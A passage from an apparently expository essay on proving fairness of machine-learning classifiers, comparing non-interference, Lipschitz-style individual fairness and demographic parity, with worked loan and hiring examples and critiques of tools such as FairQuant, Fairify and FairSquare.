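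Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on the 25 networks from the Fairify study and on seven of their own, which they trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. It found violating pairs in all 32. The share of the input space that it proved fair ranged from 19% to 99.8%, and no network took longer than eight minutes. Four of the results show how much the networks differ:

| Data | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Time | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
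|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 16 | 18 | 0.4 seconds | 96.4% | 0% | 3.6% |
| German credit | 20 | 9 | 7 seconds | 58.4% | 0% | 41.6% |
| Census | 13 | 128 | 4 minutes | 19.1% | 0% | 80.9% |
| COMPAS | 6 | 10,000 | 101 seconds | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

The largest network was one of the easiest, probably because it reads only six inputs. This fits what Urban and colleagues found with Libra.

Once FairQuant has cut a box many times and finds one violating pair inside it, it stops and counts the whole box as undecided, so the undecided share is not the share of violations. The percentages are shares of possible inputs, not of real people. The German data has over 435 trillion possible combinations of inputs and 1,000 actual borrowers, and FairQuant gives every combination the same weight. Kim and colleagues note that one could instead weight each box by how common the people in it are.

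Unsurprisingly, ordinary training never produced a network that passes. If u varies continuously, non-interference requires every group to have exactly the same boundary between approval and refusal. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, and nothing in it makes those boundaries match.

Removing bias from the training data does not ensure that a network ignores a protected attribute. Urban and colleagues took one age group from the German credit data and copied it to every other age, so that age made no difference to anyone's credit rating. In networks trained on this data, age still changed the decision for requests above 1,000 euros, over a median of 6.7% of the input space. The median was 23.4% for networks trained on deliberately biased data. The training data covers only a small part of the input space, and elsewhere the network's output can still depend on age.

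Some researchers relax the requirement near the boundary. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), which deals with networks built from gates such as AND and OR, also compares two runs, but requires equal classes only if the network's confidence on one of the two inputs is above a threshold. For the hiring network, we can use the distance of o from 0 as the confidence. In the six unequal pairs, this distance is never more than 0.56. With a threshold of 0.6, the network would pass, although it still rejects six kinds of men and hires the matching women. The relaxed requirement doesn't protect borderline applicants, for whom gender is most likely to change the decision.

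### Training a network to stay fair

Developers could also try to build the property into the network. *SMiLE* (2025) aims to do this for a wider family of properties that compare several runs. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) proposes a method specifically for non-interference, which starts with a network that Fairify has proved fair and then trains it in a way meant to keep it fair.

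The training uses randomised response, a technique for protecting people's answers to sensitive survey questions. Each time the algorithm uses a person's record, it keeps the true g with a certain probability and otherwise substitutes another value. The network still takes g as an input but trains on noisy values of it.

Only the first two of the four steps in Zhang and Sun's proof hold exactly, although they present the result as a guarantee for every possible input.

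| Step | Claim | How it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fair start | A fair network exists, for example one with all weights at zero | exactly |
| Composition | If no neuron feeding the output changes with g, the output does not either | exactly |
| Update | A fair network stays fair if each weight's gradient is the same for every g, or if its gradients over all values of g sum to zero | to first order |
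| Randomised response | With the right amount of noise, the gradients sum to zero | in expectation |

The composition step restates the typing rule for operations, under which an expression is low if everything in it is low. A type checker reads the labels off the program, but here someone has to show that each neuron's value stays the same when g changes. Both rules give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary.

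The update step relies on gradients. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the output changes as the weight changes, so it predicts the effect of a very small step. A real step has a definite size and can turn a neuron on. Here is a small network in which that happens, with u between 0 and 1 and g equal to 0 or 1:

k = ReLU(a·u)
m = ReLU(g + k − 2)
o = k − m − 1.1

Suppose a is 0.9. The sum inside m is then at most 1 + 0.9 − 2 = −0.1, so m is off for everyone. Neither the output nor any gradient depends on g, and the condition for a safe update holds. Now suppose training raises a to 1.2. For two applicants with u = 1, o becomes 0.1 for the one with g = 0 and −0.1 for the one with g = 1, so the network approves one and refuses the other. Smaller steps only postpone the problem, because one of them eventually raises a above 1, and from then on the output depends on g.

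The randomised-response step holds only on average. Suppose we code two groups as −1 and +1, let a fair coin decide which value the network sees, and start the weight on g at 0. The expected change in the weight is then 0, because the records' contributions in the two directions cancel over many coin tosses. In a single batch they cancel only by chance. Zhang and Sun use batches of 64. Even if every record moves the weight by the same amount, only about one batch in ten splits exactly 32 to 32, and the other nine move the weight away from 0. If the contributions always cancelled, the weight would stay at 0 and the network would ignore g, which a developer can achieve by leaving g out.

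Zhang and Sun conclude in their theorem that the updated network "is expected to be individually fair". In the proposition they draw from it, they replace "expected" with "guaranteed". They show that larger samples make large deviations rarer, but rare deviations can still add up over thousands of updates.

The starting check is also too weak for the steps that follow. Fairify checks that two applicants get the same class, but the update step requires their outputs to be numerically equal. A network that outputs 0.500 for one group and 0.501 for another passes Fairify but doesn't meet the update step's condition.

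### What the verified networks had learned

A network that gives everyone the same answer satisfies non-interference, so the accuracy of the proved networks also matters. The table compares it with the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, on the four datasets that the other tools also used. Where Zhang and Sun tested several protected attributes, the trained networks' accuracies differ by at most half a percentage point.

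| Data | Always the most common class | Start, proved fair | After their training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | about 76% | 75.4% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Bank | about 88% | 71.0% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| German credit | about 70% | 75.6% | 75.0–75.5% | 75.5% |
| COMPAS | about 54% | 55.6% | 67.8% | 72.5% |

On the census and COMPAS data, the networks that Fairify proved fair were about as accurate as a classifier that always gives the same answer. On the bank data, the starting network was much less accurate than such a classifier. We can therefore learn little about useful classifiers from these proofs.

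The trained networks clearly learned something on the census and COMPAS data, and on the census data they lost almost no accuracy compared with ordinary training. On the bank data they did barely better than always giving the same answer, and on the German data training did not improve on the initial network.

Zhang and Sun then changed g in every test record and counted how often the decision stayed the same. With their networks, it always did. With ordinarily trained networks, it stayed the same for about 97% of records when g was race in the census data, but only 26% when g was gender in a dataset on law students. This is good evidence that their method makes violations rare among people like those in the data. The test does not cover the rest of the input space, where the hard cases for the verifiers usually lie.

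They did not run a verifier on the trained networks because they thought the theorem made this unnecessary. Running one would have been feasible, because their main network has five hidden layers with 124 neurons in total, and FairQuant had already analysed four networks with the same numbers of layers and neurons in about four minutes or less each.

Zhang and Sun also argue that trained networks are much harder to verify than untrained ones, but they misread the results they use as an example. They report that Fairify spent 178 minutes on one census network and found 15 of 21 boxes unfair. In Biswas and Rajan's results, Fairify proved those 15 boxes fair, and 178 is the average number of seconds per box.

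### When no field holds the attribute

All of these tools need a table with a column for g. A job application in plain text has no such column, though the applicant's sex may show in a first name, a pronoun, a women's college or a gap for maternity leave. Similarly, no single pixel in a photograph encodes it. The search for u, g₁ and g₂ cannot begin because nobody has specified which part of the input is g and which is u.

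The number of inputs is a further obstacle. A census record has 13 inputs, so cutting each input's range in half gives 8,192 boxes. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and cutting those ranges in half gives a 237-digit number of boxes. Biswas and Rajan accept that images and text would need a different approach.

For text, researchers usually make the pairs by rewriting. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested how language models rate the urgency of emergency patients. It changed the gender and first name in 9,346 case descriptions and kept the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same. It excluded another 22 descriptions from the comparison because they had no counterpart.

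A rewrite of this kind changes more than one thing, since a first name can also suggest race or age. To separate the effect of the name from that of the gender word, *EQUITRIAGE* ran three further versions on two of the models, including one that removed both and kept the patient's age. This separation would be unnecessary if the input had a column for g, which could be changed alone. The test also covers only the descriptions that the models read, so it is not a proof.

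A language model's outputs are also harder to compare than loan decisions, because the model may word two equally good answers differently. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore aims for similar behaviour on the task, rather than identical text, when two prompts differ only in a demographic expression. It trains models towards this goal but does not certify that they reach it. A proof would need an exact definition of similar behaviour and a list of the expressions that count as changing only g.

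## The case for treating similar people similarly

Non-interference compares an applicant only with a double whose other inputs are identical. On the second view, a lender also owes similar treatment to applicants whose records differ only in ways that don't matter for a loan. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this precise in the distance form of individual fairness, Δ(f(x), f(y)) ≤ m(x, y). This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes. The measure m is specific to a task, since two people may be alike as borrowers but not as nurses. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose m in public. The lender may then choose the classifier that best suits its business from those that satisfy the condition. At least one always exists, because a classifier that treats everyone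 the same satisfies the condition under any m.

### Like treatment for unlike records

The main argument for this view is that two people can deserve the same treatment even though several of their features differ. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into engineering and whose less talented students go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. A firm that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent in finance. Because it ignores group membership, it recruits the minority's less talented students.

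A small version of the example shows that the two conditions differ. Let g be a person's group and u the subject they studied. The measure m puts two people at distance 0 if they are equally talented and at distance 1 otherwise.

| Applicant | Talent | Rule 1: hire from finance | Rule 2: hire the talented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, engineering | high | refuse | hire |
| Minority, finance | low | hire | refuse |
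| Majority, engineering | low | refuse | refuse |
| Majority, finance | high | hire | hire |

A rule that hires applicants from finance satisfies non-interference because it never reads their group. It fails the distance form, which requires similar people to be treated similarly, because it hires one talented applicant and refuses another at distance 0 from the first. A rule that hires talented applicants satisfies the distance form but fails non-interference, because changing an engineer's group changes the decision.

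Non-interference is a distance condition in which m puts two people at distance 0 if they have the same u, and at distance 1 otherwise. Two decisions are never more than 1 apart, so the condition constrains only people with the same u, who must get the same decision.

### Types that measure sensitivity

A type checker can prove bounds of this sort. *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* (Reed and Pierce, 2010) presents a programming language whose types record how much an output can change when an input changes. The language was designed for differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's record has almost no effect on the published results of a database query. Dwork and colleagues show that their fairness condition generalises differential privacy, with people in place of databases, so the same kind of type can be used for both.

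A sensitivity type gives a number s for each input, where a security type gives a label. If the input changes by t, the output changes by at most s × t. For simple arithmetic the rules come down to this:

| Piece of program | Sensitivity to an input x |
|---|---|
| constant | 0 |
| the variable x | 1 |
| any other input variable | 0 |
| k × e, for a fixed number k | the size of k, times the sensitivity of e |
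| e₁ + e₂ | the sum of the two sensitivities |
| comparison e ≥ k | 0 if e has sensitivity 0, otherwise infinite |

Suppose a lender sets the probability of approval from a credit score (1 to 10), years in work (0 to 10) and a group (0 or 1):

p := 0.05 × score + 0.02 × years + 0.1 × g

The variable "score" has sensitivity 1 to itself, so the first term has sensitivity 0.05 to the score. The other two terms work the same way, and the sum has sensitivity 0.05 to the score, 0.02 to years and 0.1 to g. The soundness theorem, which *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy* (2020) proves for a later language, turns these numbers into a bound on any two runs:

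|p − p′| ≤ 0.05 × |score − score′| + 0.02 × |years − years′| + 0.1 × |g − g′|

The program satisfies the distance form if the right-hand side never exceeds m. Adding up the three differences is one option. Wunder et al. describe two types for a pair of values, one that adds the two distances and one that takes the larger.

If the lender changes the weight on g to 0, the sensitivity to g becomes 0 × 1 = 0. Changing g alone then never changes p, which is non-interference. The security typing rules would still reject this program. But sensitivity types also raise false alarms, such as giving g + (−1) × g a sensitivity of 2 although it always equals 0.

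Relational refinement types are more precise. They attach to each variable a formula about its values in two runs. For the loan program, non-interference means that if score = score′ and years = years′, then p = p′, with no condition on g. The original program fails this test, but it passes if p = p′ is relaxed to |p − p′| ≤ 0.1. A formula can also allow the group to change p by up to 0.1 only at scores below 6, which a single number can't express. As in self-composition, someone has to prove a claim about two runs, usually with the help of a solver, but the types let the checker do this one piece of the program at a time.

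### Why a threshold breaks the bound

Most lenders must eventually say yes or no, as c2 does. Suppose a regulator chooses an m that ignores the group and counts each point of difference in credit score as 0.2. c2 then fails because it refuses a score of 7 and approves a score of 8. Finer scores make this worse, because 7.99 and 8 are only 0.002 apart under m and still lead to opposite decisions. No finite sensitivity covers every such pair, so the table gives comparisons an infinite sensitivity.

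Dwork and colleagues restore the bound by letting the classifier randomise its decisions. Δ then measures the difference between two people's chances of approval. The table shows c2 and two randomised alternatives that satisfy the regulator's condition.

| Credit score | c2 | Chance rises by 20 points per score | c2 with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 6 | 0% | 20% | 22% |
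| 7 | 0% | 40% | 34% |
| 8 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 80% | 66% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The last column uses randomised smoothing, a method from *Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020). It adds random noise to the applicant's inputs before running the classifier, and it works for any classifier. The probability of noise of size r, as measured by m, falls off as e^(−2r). If two applicants are a distance t apart, the chance of any outcome differs between them by at most a factor of e^(2t). Their approval probabilities therefore differ by at most (e^(2t) − 1)/(e^(2t) + 1), which is never more than t.

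Randomising has drawbacks. With noise, c2 refuses 22% of applicants who have the best possible score. In either scheme, two people with identical records can get different answers, and the one who is refused may not be consoled by having had an equal chance.

The lender must also decide each application by an actual random draw. If it instead approves everyone whose chance is at least 50%, both alternatives become c2 again. Dwork and colleagues prove that nothing a lender does with the drawn outcome can break the bound, but their proof doesn't cover rounding the probability before the draw.

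### Certificates for learned models

A global certificate guarantees that any two similar people get the same decision, while a local one guarantees only that everyone similar to a particular person gets the same decision as that person.

Suppose a global certificate guarantees that any two people within some fixed distance of each other get the same yes-or-no decision. If the inputs vary continuously, the classifier must then give everyone the same decision, because we can get from any applicant to any other in steps shorter than that distance, and the decision can't change at any step. A useful certificate therefore has to compare only people with identical continuous inputs, cover only some people, or bound a probability instead of a decision.

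John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) took the first approach in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*. Their method is global and lets the user set a permitted difference for each input. In the experiments they allowed any difference in the protected attributes and none elsewhere, which is the exact form. Of 24 models on four datasets, they proved 10 fair, found violating pairs in 10 and could not settle the other four. The checks took between a tenth of a second and 78 minutes. Random testing with 50,000 samples found no violations in six models for German credit data, although the verifier had found violations in two of them.

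Half the models were trained with the protected attributes set to 0 in every training record. All four linear models trained this way passed, but two of the four that use a radial basis function kernel failed. Models with this kernel classify applicants by their closeness to the training records, and an applicant's real race or sex still affects that closeness.

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) uses local certificates. It defines similarity with a logical formula, which might require two people to match on every category except race and to have numerical inputs that differ by no more than a set amount. One network, the encoder, turns each record into a list of numbers and is trained to push similar people's lists close together. For a given applicant, a solver finds a box that contains the lists of everyone similar, then proves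 that a second model, the classifier, makes the same decision throughout the box. The company that builds the classifier needs only the box, not the formula.

The table gives the share of people in the test data who received a certificate when the formula allowed differences in both categories and numbers.

| Data | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, their training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, theirs |
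|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 47.5% | 97.6% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| COMPAS | 30.9% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 63.7% |
| German credit | 68.0% | 95.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Health | 24.7% | 97.3% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law students | 11.6% | 28.9% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

The gains are large, and a certificate took 1.23 seconds or less on average. The German result is less impressive than it looks because always predicting the most common class is about as accurate.

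A person without a certificate may still have been treated equally, because the box may also contain lists that belong to nobody similar. This casts doubt on two figures from Zhang and Sun, who report that changing gender left the decision the same for 25.6% of law students after ordinary training and 51.1% with Ruoss and colleagues' method. Ruoss and colleagues give the same two numbers as the shares of law students certified under a formula about categories. If Zhang and Sun took them from there, they counted everyone without a certificate as treated unequally, and the true shares of students whose decision stayed the same are probably higher.

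In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021), Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues extended the approach to photographs, where no single input holds the protected attribute. They use a generative model, a network that produces images, to define which images count as similar. They report increases of up to 90% in certified fairness. The certificate is meaningful only if the generative model changes the intended feature and nothing else about the person.

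Randomised smoothing gives a global guarantee on probabilities. Computing the exact probabilities is impractical, so Yeom and Fredrikson estimate them from 100,000 noisy runs per applicant. For any given pair of applicants, the probability that the gap in outcomes exceeds the distance between them by more than 0.01 is then at most 0.00018. On brain recordings from an epilepsy study, a neural network reached 96.6% accuracy, against 82.2% for a linear model, and lost at most 0.2 points after smoothing under two of the three measures they tried. On their other three datasets, which concern income and crime, the network was within 1.5 points of the linear model before smoothing, so we can learn little from them about how much accuracy the method loses when a complex model has a real advantage.

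Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, also give global guarantees, without adding noise. They use a solver to bound the largest difference in predicted probability between any two people within a distance ε of each other. To make the problem manageable, they enclose each curved function in the network between straight segments. This yields an upper bound on the difference, and using more segments tightens it. The user can stop the solver early and still have a valid bound. They obtained useful bounds on four datasets, for networks with up to thousands of neurons.

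A small difference in probability can still change the decision if it crosses the threshold. Zhang and Sun tested a network trained with Benussi and colleagues' method on the German credit data. Changing the applicant's age left the decision the same for 83.5% of records, compared with 88.5% after ordinary training.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes that one bound for all pairs can be too restrictive in practice, and discusses a compromise between local and global conditions that requires the bound only within a neighbourhood of each person. It also points out that on a finite dataset every model satisfies a Lipschitz condition with some constant. An auditor therefore learns nothing from a claim that a model is "Lipschitz" on the lender's records unless the claim states the constant.

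### Who chooses the measure

The main objection to this view is that somebody has to choose m, and the guarantee is only as good as that choice. Yeom and Fredrikson prove that every model is fair under some measure, such as one that defines the distance between two people as the difference between their outcomes. Even c1, which refuses everyone in group 0 and approves everyone else, passes under a measure that puts group 0 at distance 1 from all the others. A certificate therefore isn't evidence of fairness until someone defends m on grounds that don't depend on the classifier.

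A measure with a respectable basis can also allow discrimination. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and the measure m uses something like credit score to divide people into two clusters that are far apart. The lower cluster contains 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. A lender who wants no minority customers can show everyone in the lower cluster an offensive advertisement. This drives away most of the minority and keeps most of the majority, yet it satisfies the condition. Ruoss and colleagues add that even a careful regulator may build biases into the measure without noticing.

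Defenders can reply that non-interference also involves choosing a measure of similarity. Under its measure, a score of 7 is no more similar to a score of 8 than to a score of 1, and an engineering degree means the same thing whoever holds it. Dwork and colleagues prefer to make the measure public so that people can dispute and revise it. For instance, if unequal schooling has hidden the potential of a group's strongest members, a regulator can adjust the measure to treat them as more similar to the strongest members of other groups. This reply seems right to me, but making a measure public doesn't ensure that it is a good one.

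Yeom and Fredrikson suggest starting from the model instead. They prove that, for a linear score, the tightest of their weighted measures uses the sizes of the model's coefficients as weights, the same numbers that the sensitivity types produce. In the loan program these are 0.05 for a point of credit score and 0.1 for the group, so belonging to one group counts as much as two points of credit score. A regulator may find it easier to reject that weighting than to devise a measure from scratch. Deep networks rarely have such a simple summary, so Yeom and Fredrikson smooth them towards a chosen measure.

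Others try to learn m from people's judgements. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) cites Christina Ilvento's proposal to use a human arbiter, who judges which of two people is more similar to a third. Christopher Jung and colleagues train the classifier directly on people's judgements, without assuming those judgements fit any consistent measure. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses data about connected people when similarity information is available for only some pairs.

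Similarity judgments usually cover only some pairs of people, since even the 1,000 borrowers in the German credit data form 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on a sample of pairs can guarantee fairness for all of them. Someone must also decide how close two people must be to count as similar. According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), most research improves the distance measure but leaves this cut-off vague, which is a main reason audits give inconsistent results. If the judges are loan officers who share a prejudice, a measure learned from their answers will contain it too.

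## The case for statistical independence from the protected attribute

A lender can prove that its loan program satisfies non-interference and still approve most applicants of one race and few of another. On the third view, those unequal approval rates are the problem, whatever produced them. A refused applicant goes without the loan whether the program read her race, her postcode or a combination of inputs that nobody checked. Statistical independence means that decisions carry no information about the attribute among the people who actually apply, and the usual test for it is demographic parity.

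American law on disparate impact is similar. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, describe the 80 percent rule for employment, under which an employer may have to explain itself if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of another. An employer that breaks the rule may still be acting legally, since the law allows some practices that a business needs. Datta and colleagues also show that privacy research is split in the same way as discrimination law. Some privacy definitions limit what a secret input can cause, as non-interference does, while others correspond to the third view and limit what an observer can infer about the secret from the output.

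To test for parity, an auditor needs only each person's group and the decision they received. The test therefore works for photographs and plain-text job applications, where nobody can state non-interference, and it works just as well when a committee makes the decisions. But the auditor has to know people's race or sex, and the result holds only for the population that supplied the data.

### From one program to a population

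Non-interference is a property of a function, but conditional independence lets us relate it to demographic parity, which is a property of a population. If f is deterministic and every combination of the group G and the other inputs U occurs in the population, however rarely, then f satisfies non-interference exactly when the decision D is independent of G given U.

We first prove one direction. If non-interference holds, everyone with the same other inputs u gets the same decision h(u). Among these people, the probability of decision d is 1 if d = h(u) and 0 otherwise, both overall and within each group. So D is independent of G given U.

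In the other direction, assume conditional independence, and take any u and any two groups g₁ and g₂. Let d be the decision f(g₁, u). Then

Given U = u, D equals d with probability 1 whether G is g₁ or g₂: 1 = Pr[D = d | G = g₁, U = u] = Pr[D = d | U = u] = Pr[D = d | G = g₂, U = u].

The probability on the left is 1 because f is deterministic, and the other two equalities follow from conditional independence. Members of g₂ with inputs u therefore get decision d with probability 1. Since such people exist, f(g₂, u) = d, as non-interference requires.

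The proof fails if some combinations never occur, because the last probability may then be undefined. Many combinations are missing from real populations. No 25-year-old has thirty years of work experience, and if u includes past pregnancies, few values of u occur for both sexes.

The proof also assumes that f is deterministic. If a program can flip a fair coin that isn't part of u, it can approve one group on heads and another on tails and still satisfy conditional independence.

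We can now see where a gap in approval rates comes from. For any classifier, the rate at which group g receives decision d is

Pr[D = d | G = g] = Σᵤ Pr[D = d | G = g, U = u] × Pr[U = u | G = g].

The first factor describes how the program treats members of g with inputs u, and the second describes how common those inputs are in g. Under non-interference, only the second factor can differ between groups, so any gap comes entirely from it. If G and U are independent, the second factor can't differ either, which is again the lemma of Teuber and Beckert.

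If a program has parity in every population in which G and U are independent, it must satisfy non-interference. For any u, we can imagine a population in which everybody has inputs u, and parity there means that f(g₁, u) = f(g₂, u) for all groups g₁ and g₂. Parity in only one population where G and U are independent doesn't imply non-interference, as the credit program with opposite decisions for men and women showed.

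### One district in, one district out

Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in one district and refuses everyone else. In group A, 90% of applicants live in the approved district, and in group B, 20% do. The lender's program reads only the district, so it satisfies non-interference and passes every information-flow check. Yet group B's approval rate is only 0.22 times group A's, far below the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule for employment.

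A security engineer would not object to this program, because the observer already knows the district. With equal numbers in each group, 82% of the people in the approved district belong to group A, so an observer who knows that an applicant lives there can guess A and be right 82% of the time. Learning that the lender approved the loan doesn't improve the guess.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to fairness, because the harm there is the decision itself. Datta and colleagues note that privacy often concerns what somebody knows, whereas discrimination concerns adverse actions. Race and sex are usually no secret. A lender who has met an applicant learns nothing about her race by refusing her a loan, but the refusal still harms her. They add that the probabilities relevant to privacy are an observer's degrees of belief, which depend on prior knowledge, while those relevant to discrimination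 are how often something happens to members of a group.

Parity also has drawbacks. In the district example, let p be the chance of approval in the approved district and q the chance in the other. Group A's approval rate is 0.9p + 0.1q and group B's is 0.2p + 0.8q, and these are equal only if p = q. So a lender who knows only the district, and ignores the group, can reach parity only by ignoring the district as well. A lender who also uses the group could, for example, approve everyone from group B in the approved district and a random two in nine of the group A applicants there, which gives each group a rate of 20%. The other seven in nine would then lose a loan because of their group, which non-interference forbids.

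A lender with more information can sometimes satisfy both conditions by relying on inputs that are equally common in both groups. But when the useful inputs differ between groups, someone has to choose between equal treatment at each u and equal rates overall, and no proof technique removes that choice. The third view has the better argument when the district indicates only who lives there, and a weaker one when it measures something the lender may reasonably care about, such as flood risk.

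### Leaks about a secret the program never reads

Security researchers also study observers who don't know u. An outsider who sees only the lender's decisions can learn about applicants' groups, because the decisions depend on district and district is correlated with group. Researchers call this Dalenius leakage, where a program reveals something about a secret it never reads, through a correlation with something it does read.

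The name comes from the statistician Tore Dalenius. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork credited him with the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. She showed with a parable that this goal is unachievable. If someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman, they can work out his height from a database that reports that average. Smith (2014), in *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, objects that crediting Dalenius with this goal is unfair, because in 1977 he recommended giving up on eliminating disclosure and weighing its amount against the benefit of the statistics.

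*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) works out how large such leaks can be. One of its measures is how much better an observer can guess the secret in one try after seeing the output. The following example applies the district program to 100 applicants, half from each group.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 5 |
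| Group B | 10 | 40 |

Before seeing the decisions, an observer can guess an applicant's group correctly only half the time. After seeing them, the observer does best by guessing A for approved applicants and B for refused ones, which is right for 45 + 40 = 85 of the 100 applicants. Seeing the decisions raises the observer's accuracy from 50% to 85%, a factor of 1.7.

There is a limit to this factor that holds whatever the correlation between group and district. Write C(u, d) for the probability that a classifier gives decision d to someone with inputs u, take the largest value of C(u, d) for each decision, and add these up. The logarithm of the sum is the classifier's capacity. Because the program doesn't read g, the probability that a random applicant belongs to g and gets decision d satisfies

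Pr[G = g, D = d] = Σᵤ Pr[G = g, U = u] × C(u, d) ≤ Pr[G = g] × maxᵤ C(u, d).

The observer's chance of guessing correctly is the sum, over all decisions, of the left-hand side for the most likely group. It is therefore at most the chance of guessing correctly beforehand multiplied by the sum of the largest values.

For a deterministic classifier, the largest value is 1 for each decision that somebody can receive, so the sum equals the number of possible decisions. A yes-or-no program has a sum of 2 and a capacity of one bit. The district program's factor of 1.7 is below the limit of 2. It would reach 2 only if the groups were completely segregated, with all of group A in the approved district and all of group B outside it.

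Extra knowledge about the population can lower the limit. *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow* (Bordenabe and Smith, 2016) gives techniques for finding tighter bounds when we know how common each value of the secret and of the input is, but not how the two are correlated. Suppose we know that half the applicants belong to each group and that 55% live in the approved district. Even if everyone in group A lives there, five of every 100 applicants must be members of group B who also live there. The best possible guess of an applicant's group is then right 95% of the time, so the limit falls from 2 to 1.9.

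Bordenabe and Smith also prove that a bound on leakage covers every possible correlated secret if and only if it covers every possible use of partial information about the program's own input. An observer might benefit from guessing an applicant's income to the nearest thousand, or from guessing only whether the applicant is rich. Researchers describe each such use with a gain function, a table of what each guess is worth for each true value.

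### Why a small leak can be a large injustice

The capacity bound is more reassuring about secrecy than about fairness. With ten age groups of equal size, the decisions of c1, which refuses only group 0, raise an observer's chance of guessing the right group from 10% to 20%. No yes-or-no program can raise it further. For many security purposes this would count as a minor leak, even though c1 refuses everyone in group 0 and no one else.

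The chance of guessing someone's group correctly in one try is an especially poor measure of leakage when one group is small. In Teuber and Beckert's example, 98% of people belong to the majority, and a program approves 97.9% of the majority and nobody from the minority. The program leaks nothing by this measure because a refused applicant is still slightly more likely to come from the majority, so the observer's best guess is always "majority", as it was before seeing the decision.

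Alvim and colleagues meet the same difficulty with an imperfect cancer test. One patient in 125 has the disease, and the test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 7% of those who don't. "No cancer" is the best guess after either result, so the ordinary leakage is zero. They correct for this with a gain function that values a right guess in proportion to the rarity of the true answer. The test then multiplies the expected gain by 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83.

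With that correction, leakage and demographic parity come to the same thing for two groups. If a program approves them at rates a and b, the corrected factor is

max(a, b) + max(1 − a, 1 − b) = 1 + |a − b|.

So the factor is 1 plus the gap between the approval rates, and it equals 1 exactly when the rates are equal. It is 1.7 for the district program and 1.979 for Teuber and Beckert's example, whatever the sizes of the groups. Teuber and Beckert similarly assume groups of equal size when they define their own measure, the fairness spread.

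### Parity in every population is impossible

A regulator might want a program whose decisions are independent of the protected attribute wherever it runs, so that nobody has to check the local population. Only a program that ignores all its inputs can guarantee this. If a deterministic program that doesn't read g approves people with inputs u₁ and refuses people with inputs u₂, its decisions would reveal everyone's group in a town where everyone in group A has u₁ and everyone in group B has u₂.

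The same is true of programs that toss coins. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves that the capacity bound is exact, and that the leakage about some correlated secret comes as close to it as we like. Leakage is therefore zero under every correlation only if the largest values of C(u, d), one for each decision d, add up to 1. For any u, the probabilities C(u, d) also add up to 1, so none of them can be below the largest value for its decision. Every u must have the same chance of each decision, as in a lottery.

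Datta and colleagues prove a related result about subpopulations of a single population. Suppose a company hires some men and rejects some women. In the subpopulation made up of all the men and only the rejected women, the company has hired men but no women. Similarly, if we keep only the 50 members of group A and the 40 refused members of group B from the 100 loan applicants, the approval rates are 90% for A and 0% for B.

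The result shows that a demand for parity has to specify which subpopulations it covers, even though no court would accept a subpopulation chosen by looking at the outcomes. A lender can meet a demand for equal rates for men and women in each county, but not in every subpopulation. An auditor who searches thousands of subpopulations is sure to find some with large gaps, and needs a reason for picking them that doesn't depend on the decisions.

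### Proving parity for a model of the population

A proof of parity must include a description of the people the program will apply to. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) write this description as a second program, the population model, which randomly generates imaginary applicants. They suggest that a government agency could publish such a model, perhaps based on census data, and that companies would have to test their decision programs against it. Auditors usually test a classifier on a dataset, which may not represent the whole population. A published model at least makes the assumptions about the population explicit.

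One example is a hiring program that never reads ethnicity. It hires applicants from the top five colleges, and anyone else whose years of experience minus college rank is greater than −5. In the population model, college rank (lower is better) has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, and years of experience has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Members of the minority, about 16% of applicants, have 5 added to their college rank. The program passes if the minority's hiring rate is more than 0.9 times everyone else's.

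*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool that combines the two programs into one formula. The formula has three random quantities, so the hired applicants form a region in three-dimensional space. The hiring rate is the volume of that region, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. The region has an awkward shape, but the weighted volume of a box is easy to calculate. FairSquare therefore uses a constraint solver to find boxes that lie wholly inside the region and don't overlap. Their total weighted volume is a lower bound on the hiring rate, and boxes outside the region give an upper bound in the same way. The tool adds boxes until the bounds are tight enough to answer the question, and an outsider can verify the answer by checking the boxes.

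FairSquare finds the hiring program unfair. Albarghouthi and colleagues then change it to multiply experience by five before subtracting the college rank, and FairSquare proves the new version fair. The hiring rates in the table follow from the normal distributions in the model.

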